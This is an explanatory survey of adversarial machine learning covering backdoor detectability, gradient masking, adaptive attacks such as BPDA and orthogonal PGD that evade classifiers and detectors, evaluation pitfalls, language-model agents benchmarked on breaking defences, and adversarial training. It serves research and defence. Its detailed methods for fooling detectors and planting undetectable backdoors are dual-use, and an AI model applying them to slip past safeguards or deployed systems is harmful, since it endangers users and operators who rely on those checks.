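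Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. If every sign with a yellow square in a training set is a speed limit sign, the square could be an attacker's trigger or the way a local road authority marks its speed limit signs. The researchers who proved this could identify and remove the poisoned examples if they assumed that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data.

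Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule too complicated for anyone else to work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. He proved that this is impossible if the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well.

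The proof covers reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, but not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The defender must already have examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack, because access to the model's parameters alone does not provide them. The result is most useful against an attacker who produces a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one, since the defender can learn the rule behind all of them.

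Kaneko's result also does not cover a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the parameters or manipulates the randomness used in training. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Developers who download a finished network therefore cannot rely on inspection alone. They also have to consider who trained it and whether anyone could have altered it since.

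## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

One successful attack shows that a defence fails, but to show that it holds, its designers would have to rule out every attack within the threat model, and they can usually try only a few. When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust around that input, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

Many attacks fail because they are weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that its designers had tested with attacks of only 10 steps, each a tenth of the largest change allowed. An attack that starts from the original picture can then reach that limit only if every step goes in the same direction. Faulty software can also hide successful attacks. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), PGD in the four most-used attack libraries returned the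 picture from the last step, even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Some attacks fail because the defence hides the gradient. If the gradient is zero, wrong or random, PGD makes no progress, even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can get around it.

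### How a defence hides the gradient

Some defences include a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope is zero and PGD does not move. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the classifier's input changes by 16.

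Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for attacking defences that include a step without a useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces that step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, this can be a function that returns the picture unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it is usually good enough to find an adversarial example.

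Randomness can also hide the gradient. One 2018 defence resizes each picture at random and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions. A change computed for one version may fail on the next. An attacker does not need to try every version, though the defence's designers called an attack on a much larger set of versions "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues estimated the average gradient from a sample of versions at each step, using Expectation over Transformation, the averaging that helps a printed sign pattern work from many angles. Their attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the designers' strongest attack. Athalye's team counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

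Long computations can make a gradient vanish or explode. Some defences clean up a picture in many stages before classifying it, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the stages together. If 200 stages each have a slope of 0.9, the product is less than one billionth, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is about 190 million. BPDA can avoid this problem by skipping the clean-up on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used it against PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

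An attacker can also search among pictures that the clean-up should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce, so a perfect clean-up would not alter a misleading digit that came from the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues found such digits by searching over the generator's inputs, but Defense-GAN's real clean-up was imprecise enough to alter them. Their BPDA attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time.

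Rounding in computer arithmetic can also erase a gradient. A sigmoid function maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. For a score of 20, the result is so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero. A 2019 defence combined the answers of many two-way classifiers as an error-correcting code, passing each score through a sigmoid and then taking logarithms. Its designers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 20% by removing the sigmoid and a logarithm and using Carlini and Wagner's loss. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted the attack five times and kept any successful input found along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

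### One defence from claim to failure

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, was designed to stop networks from behaving almost linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1.

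PGD cannot follow a gradient through these jumps, so the designers built their own white-box attack for encoded pictures. They reported 50% robust accuracy against that attack on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255. The figure rose to 80% when they added adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.

In their own results, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. This was more damage than the white-box attack did, even though that attack had full knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so the white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

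Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA. They used the real encoding on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, a version in which each entry rises gradually with the pixel value. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported 50% to 0%, and even half the budget reduced it to 1%. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the network unable to resist a stronger one.

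### Two re-evaluations

Thermometer encoding was one of nine methods that Athalye and colleagues tested, each under its own threat model. The methods came from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held, though the claim for one was only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

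Researchers then began to test their defences more thoroughly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr's team chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas. They got past all of them, including several detectors.

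The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some of these reused attacks optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would not have found an adversarial example.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradient. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture. Their attack cut the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version of the defence from a reported 50% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

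The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the underlying ideas might improve robustness in another form. But the designers knew about adaptive attacks and tried them, and their figures were still badly wrong. Few defences are re-examined. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

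### Checks on an evaluation

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly, and an evaluator can look for them without knowing what went wrong.

Taking more steps should never make an attack less successful. If single-step FGSM fools a classifier more often than multi-step PGD, PGD has got stuck. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget generally stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million.

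A larger budget must make an attack more successful, and an unlimited one must bring its success rate to 100%, because the attacker can then replace the picture with one from another class. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every picture the same plain grey, which leaves the classifier guessing. On a task with ten classes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, but the designers of the error-correcting-code defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. They took the fall in accuracy as evidence that their defence did not hide gradients, but accuracy so far above chance showed that the attack was failing.

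White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can also use every black-box method. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing them picture by picture, since an average can hide pictures on which only the black-box attack works. Random guessing is a simple version of the same test. If 100,000 random changes within the budget turn up an adversarial example that PGD missed, the evaluator should improve PGD before trusting its result.

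An evaluator can also test the attack by running it on the network with the defence removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended network is not evidence that the defence works. For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first, confirming that the attack works, and then restoring the randomness gradually.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole list. They also note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy every item. The checks catch common mistakes, but an attack can pass them all and still miss a weakness particular to the defence.

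They also insist that the attacker should know everything about the defence except a small secret, which must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's answers. Gmail's secret scrambling key may not be easy to replace, because a model trained on bytes scrambled with one key would probably need retraining for another.

### Leaderboards and standard attacks

A leaderboard lets researchers compare defences under the same attack. *RobustBench* (2020), the best-known one for image classifiers, ranks them by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found. The leaderboard marks an entry when AutoAttack's output suggests that its result may be unreliable.

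*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors caught nearly all the images AutoAttack produced with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection, so this result is weak evidence that the detectors would catch an attacker who does.

A standard attack must itself be strong and correctly programmed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested this by giving each attack the same allowance of 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. For every picture, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's score on one classifier is equivalent to

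$$\xi=\frac{\varepsilon_0-\bar d}{\varepsilon_0-\bar d_*}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change the attack needed, $\bar d_*$ is the average of the smallest changes found by any attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest of those smallest changes. Failures count as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the smallest changes for two pictures are 2 and 4 brightness steps, and an attack needs 3 and 4. Its score is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%.

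No attack scored 100% on average across the classifiers, so even the best missed some smaller changes. Two libraries' versions of APGD scored very differently on CIFAR-10, mainly because the weaker one started from five random points instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. The extra starts would have helped with unlimited computing, so the low score partly reflects the benchmark's limit on passes. On ImageNet in L-infinity, another version that used the DLR loss by default scored 97%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%.

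A defence that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several recent examples. One attack was more effective than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 16 of 20 defended models. Defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had looked robust until researchers computed their gradients correctly and ran them enough times to account for their randomness. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can also hide the gradients that many attacks rely on under some training settings.

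In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a robustness score that needs no attack. It measures how closely the pattern of a classifier's gradient follows the edges in the picture, which it tends to do in robust networks. Across 38 models, the score ordered pairs of models the same way as PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked 14 image classifiers in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one large model. That makes it useful for choosing which models to test properly. But a defence that hides its gradient could distort the score as well, and agreement with standard attacks is no evidence of how a model would handle untried ones.

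### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so few defences are tested against them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must produce adversarial images that fool the defence.

To choose the defences for the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable, varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it depended on outdated software, so only 51 implementations from 46 papers remained. They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

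| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defences in the original, messier code. So an agent's score on tidy exercises is a poor guide to how well it will do on real research code.

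The agents may have failed to find a working attack on some of the 63% of published defences that survived, so those defences are not necessarily robust. A successful attack does not always discredit the original defence, because the benchmark sometimes uses a simplified version of the defence or poor settings. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much, so memory of those papers probably explains little of the result.

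Much stronger models have also since replaced the ones tested, so these figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### Robustness as a legal requirement

Cinà and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. Article 15 calls for an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Talluri cites a legal analysis that found the article difficult to turn into technical standards. Without a fixed test, the result depends heavily on which attack a developer chooses, and even on which software library supplies it. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a weak attack may be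 invalid and leave users exposed. A fixed test would make results easier to compare, but developers could design defences that pass it and still fail against an adaptive attack.

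## Can a misleading input be detected?

If a service can recognise an adversarial example as suspicious, it can refuse it, ask for another picture or pass it to a person, without working out the correct label. Researchers have largely considered detection easier than correct classification. A detector that checks each input on its own could also catch a transfer attack that arrives as a single picture, which a record of past queries cannot reveal.

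Most detectors score how suspicious an input looks and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of adversarial examples flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of ordinary inputs flagged).

### What detectors measure

One way to detect adversarial examples is to train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for adversarial examples to the original network. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the pixels, and Metzen and colleagues trained one on values from inside the original network. Such a detector learns whatever distinguishes the attacks in its training set, which may be specific to those attacks rather than common to all adversarial examples.

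Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the numbers in a hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much those numbers normally vary:

$$d_c(x)^2=\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of hidden values for input $x$, $\mu_c$ is their average over training examples of the predicted class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which measures how much the values vary, both individually and together. Suppose a layer has two unrelated values, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input that differs from the average by 1 in only the first value is at a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, but one that differs by 1 in only the second is at a distance of 10, so the detector would flag it.

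Local intrinsic dimensionality, or local dimension, measures how quickly the number of training examples around an input grows as the search radius increases. If doubling the radius raises the number from 10 to 40, the examples are spread out as they would be on a surface, and the local dimension is 2. If the number rises to 320, the local dimension is 5. The idea is that an attack pushes an input off the thin region where ordinary data lie, so its neighbours surround it in more directions.

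Any detector that reads a classifier's hidden layers works only with the network it was built for. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a way to adapt an existing detector when a company replaces its classifier, though training a new detector remained competitive when little data was available.

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on a picture with its output on a simplified copy that is blurred or has fewer brightness levels. Suppose a classifier gives an altered picture of a cat a 90% probability of showing a dog, but gives the blurred copy only 20%. The detector flags the picture because blurring an ordinary photograph rarely changes the output that much.

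A detector can also use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore ordinary inputs, and flag inputs that the autoencoder restores badly. This reconstruction error can be a very weak signal. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports that the error hardly differed between ordinary and adversarial images in a recent vision-language model.

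### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They considered an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows its design but not its parameters or exact training data, and one who knows all of these. In each case they used their own L2 attack to try to make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label.

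Even against an attacker who did not know about them, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed. One reason was that the designers had tested them against weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of examples made with simple methods such as FGSM, but did far worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives results for four of the detectors. The last column shows how much larger the average change to the input was when the attacker knew everything and also had to evade the detector.

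| Detector | Caught when the attacker did not know of it | Increase in the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the network | 98.5% on MNIST | 10% on MNIST |
| Separate network on the pixels | 98% on MNIST | 13% on MNIST |
| Separate network on hidden values | 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| Density of hidden values | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 86% on MNIST |

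The 34% increase raised the average L2 distance only from 0.17 to 0.23, and the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. The density detector flags inputs whose hidden values are far from those of training examples with the same label. On MNIST, evading it took changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it gave no useful signal, because it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical of their new class than the original photographs were of theirs.

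A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel split each image into components, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusual values in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the images, which is black in almost every MNIST digit. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe the border pixels, and the attacks had turned those pixels very slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the last components unchanged.

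Keeping the parameters secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, used one half to train the defended network with the extra class, and gave the other half to the attacker to train a surrogate. The transfer attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without the defence, and the changes were only 4% larger.

Feature squeezing was not among the ten. Sharma and Chen broke it in 2018 with a stronger attack, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field.

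### How an attack serves two goals at once

An attacker who knows about a detector needs both the wrong label and a low suspicion score. Carlini and Wagner's solution was to merge the classifier and the detector into one function with an additional class. For a classifier with ten classes, the additional score is

$$G(x)_{11}=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_{j\le 10}Z(x)_j$$

where $Z$ denotes the classifier's scores and $D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. Suppose the highest of the ten class scores is 10. If $D$ is 0.2, the eleventh score is 12, so the merged function outputs "adversarial". If $D$ is −0.2, the eleventh score is 8 and the ordinary class wins. An input that makes the merged function output the chosen class has therefore fooled both parts, and the attacker can run the usual attack on it without further changes.

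Multiplying by the top class score keeps the eleventh score on the same scale as the others, which gradient descent needs. This approach failed against a detector that runs the network 30 times with random neurons switched off (dropout) and flags inputs for which the outputs differ. The detector calculates this difference from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, and it still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated it only after replacing the merged function with a different loss. Testing with the first attack alone would have made the detector look fairly robust.

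The more common approach is to add the classifier's loss to the detector's score, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and minimise the sum. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still labels the picture correctly, which uses up the perturbation budget without helping the attacker. A different weight might avoid this, but the right one is unknown in advance and may change during the search.

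Their remedy is to pursue one goal at a time. While the classifier does not yet give the chosen label, each step works on the label, and once it does, each step works on the detector. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, however, so a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that affects the other goal:

$$\text{step}=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d$$

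Here $g_c$ is the direction that moves the picture towards the chosen label fastest, and $g_d$ is the direction that lowers suspicion fastest. Suppose a picture has two pixels, $g_c$ is (1, 0) and $g_d$ is (−0.6, 0.8). Following $g_c$ would raise suspicion. The formula gives (0.64, 0.48), which is at right angles to $g_d$, so a small step leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged and still makes 64% of the progress towards the label. Once the classifier gives the chosen label, $g_c$ and $g_d$ swap places in the formula, so a small step lowers suspicion with almost no effect on the label.

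Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had broken. Honeypot plants shortcuts in the classifier, much like backdoors, and flags inputs that trigger them. Dense Layer Analysis uses a second classifier to examine the first one's hidden layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a similar network given a transformed version of the image. The fourth detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels, using a method from steganalysis (the search for hidden messages in images). The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label and went undetected, using the better of the one-goal-at-a-time attack and its orthogonal version.

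| Detector | Designers' own attacks | Budget 0.01, 5% false alarms | Budget 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 62% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, every attack succeeded. Even a threshold that would reject half of all legitimate inputs stopped fewer than half of the attacks. The evidence is a little weaker for the steganalysis detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its final stage with a small neural network when they rebuilt it. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal version of the attack succeeded only 37% of the time, less than half as often as the simpler version.

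### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to distrust strong detection claims than these failures, which could have come from bad designs. A detector is robust at an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that rejects nothing and correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

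The new classifier first runs the detector on its input, $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier keeps the label. If not, it searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search must still find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted input, $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

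$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\;=\;\varepsilon$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is correct too. The argument holds for each image separately, so the classifier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least as high as the detector's at $\varepsilon$.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but correct only one.

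The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$ that it labels differently. This reduces clean accuracy somewhat, since the detector also rejects ordinary images that lie too close to a decision boundary.

Tramèr's classifier needs too much computation to run in practice. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a detector robust at 8/255, it searches all changes of up to 4 brightness steps in each of 3,072 values. That makes $9^{3072}$ pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search might be faster at finding a picture that the detector accepts, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

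The construction is still useful as a plausibility check, because it needs no more training data than the detector did. The evidence, including Schmidt and colleagues' results, suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier far more robust than any known one would therefore be a breakthrough, even if the classifier were too slow to use. When a detector's reported results imply such a classifier, it is more likely that the designers tested it with attacks that were too weak.

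Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best available. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 budget of 2.9. That implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best existing one reached 30%. Another detector's claimed robust accuracy on MNIST was 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace the digit with another one.

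Tramèr chose detectors whose published figures were easy to convert, so the 14 are not a random sample. He treated their results as claims about the worst case, though most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and some may not have intended such claims. The proof also requires a distance metric, so it does not cover adversarial patches, whose size in pixels does not obey the triangle inequality.

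Certified defences provide a test of the theory that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255. At twice those limits, the classifier's guaranteed accuracy was 33% and the detector's was 32%. The ability to reject inputs seems to double the perturbation a defence can withstand, with little further benefit.

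### A hundred attacks among a million inputs

A detector that no attacker tries to evade can still be hard to use, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 2%. It raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 2% of the other 999,900 inputs, which makes 19,998 false alarms. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

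$$\Pr(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

which here is 0.47%, or about one in 210. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, the service pays for 335 hours of work to find 95 attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one ordinary input in 10,500.

This problem usually doesn't show up in test sets. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* used equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images. On such a set, 98% of the alarms from the same detector, with 95% detection and 2% false alarms, would be real. According to the 2019 review, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. An operator needs both to work out how a detector would perform on real traffic.

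### The detectors of 2026

Newer detectors use more elaborate signals, and their designers are more likely to test them against attacks aimed at the detector itself. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. A small network then detects unusual patterns in the similarities, and in how they change when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls*, adds sparse autoencoders to a vision-language model, where they are meant to separate the model's overlapping features. It flags an image that activates too many of the features that known attacks activate.

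*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs at once. Its statistic measures how widely the hidden values spread across the batch and how much they fluctuate when random noise is added to each image. The test sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the batch together with known clean images and recomputing the statistic, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% per batch.

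*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a verifier, which is a copy of the classifier trained further on adversarial examples. These examples fool both the original classifier and the verifier as trained so far, and they imitate the typical internal activations, or signature, of the wrong class. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability.

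The table compares results on ordinary attacks with results on attacks that also target the detector. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so random guessing gives 50%. STL-10 is a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but larger.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks | Attacks on the detector too |
|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | AUC of 91% to almost 100% | average AUC of 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10 |
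| SAEgis, three layers | caught 91% to 100% | not reported |
| USAD, batches of 10 | flagged every batch | flagged 82% of batches |
| Signature-guided verifier | not reported | caught 43% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on STL-10 |

The AUC of 79% for response profiles is not very reassuring. The verifier had the same AUC on CIFAR-10 but caught only 22% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. The attack on response profiles may also have been weak. In the same tests, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance kept an AUC of 74% against PGD on CIFAR-10. In *Learning to Verify*, an attack on a simplified version of that detector reduced the AUC to 0.6%, meaning the detector nearly always scored adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary photographs. The two experiments used different classifiers, but the gap is very large.

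SAEgis's results apply only to attackers who don't try to evade it. After training on one attack, it also detected two stronger ones when it combined three layers of the model, but with a single layer near the text side it caught as few as 28% of them. Its false alarm rate also depended on the kind of image. With features and a threshold taken from medical images, it was meant to flag 2% of clean images, but its precision in one test on general photographs implies that it flagged 22%.

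USAD, a statistical test that examines a classifier's hidden values, held up best against a direct attack. It flagged almost all batches of 20 inputs when every input was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that an older statistical test on pixels could not distinguish even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs from clean ones, so examining hidden values seems to help a great deal. But when 80% of a batch of 50 was clean, USAD's detection rate fell to 35%, even against ordinary PGD. If 100 hostile inputs were spread among a million, at least 99.5% of batches of 50 would contain none, and the test would still raise about 1,000 false alarms in 20,000 batches. It also reacts to any change in the data, even a harmless one.

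The verifier's figures are modest but believable. It caught fewer than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By Tramèr's reduction, that implies a robust accuracy of at most 43% at 4/255, which is below the 79% that existing classifiers reached. Simpler detectors in the same tests, based on the classifier's confidence or hidden values, missed at least 97% of attacks aimed at them. The verifier also missed 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3.0, but that budget is six times the usual one and allows larger changes overall than the L-infinity attacks did.

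The verifier's resistance came from a form of adversarial training rather than from the signatures. A version trained without signatures let through 51% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 57% for the full version, although it was less accurate on clean images. Without any training on attacks against itself, the verifier let through 99.8%.

### Where detection still helps

Detection is most useful when a false alarm does little harm. A phone that unlocks by face can prompt the user for a second photograph, and few people will mind if this happens once in 50 attempts. Detection is less useful in a car approaching a junction, because the car still has to read the sign even if the detector flags the image.

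A service can also use a detector to choose which inputs get a slower check. In the earlier example, the detector would flag about 20,000 of the million inputs, so the slower check would run on only 2% of traffic. If that check catches 95% of the attacks it receives and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the detector, it leaves 90 true alarms and 200 false ones, which a person could review in an afternoon. Assuming independence is optimistic, and an attacker who knows both checks can try to evade both.

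Many attackers do not know that a detector exists, or cannot test against it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the dropout detector designed by Feinman and colleagues caught 95% of CIFAR-10 attacks by such attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues found attackers evading phishing filters with crude methods. The defender's advantage is fragile, because knowing a detector's general design can be enough to get past it. Batch tests instead suit a sudden flood of hostile inputs, because those inputs make up a large share of the traffic.

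## What is adversarial training, and how much robustness does it give?

In adversarial training, a developer generates adversarial examples against a classifier during training and teaches it to label them correctly. Many other defences failed once someone designed an attack for them, but adversarial training has kept most of its claimed robustness, and the leading models on the RobustBench leaderboard all use it. Even so, the best model on the leaderboard mislabels about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack when each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the usual limit.

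### The objective and the algorithm

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising adversarial risk, the average worst loss within the perturbation budget, instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

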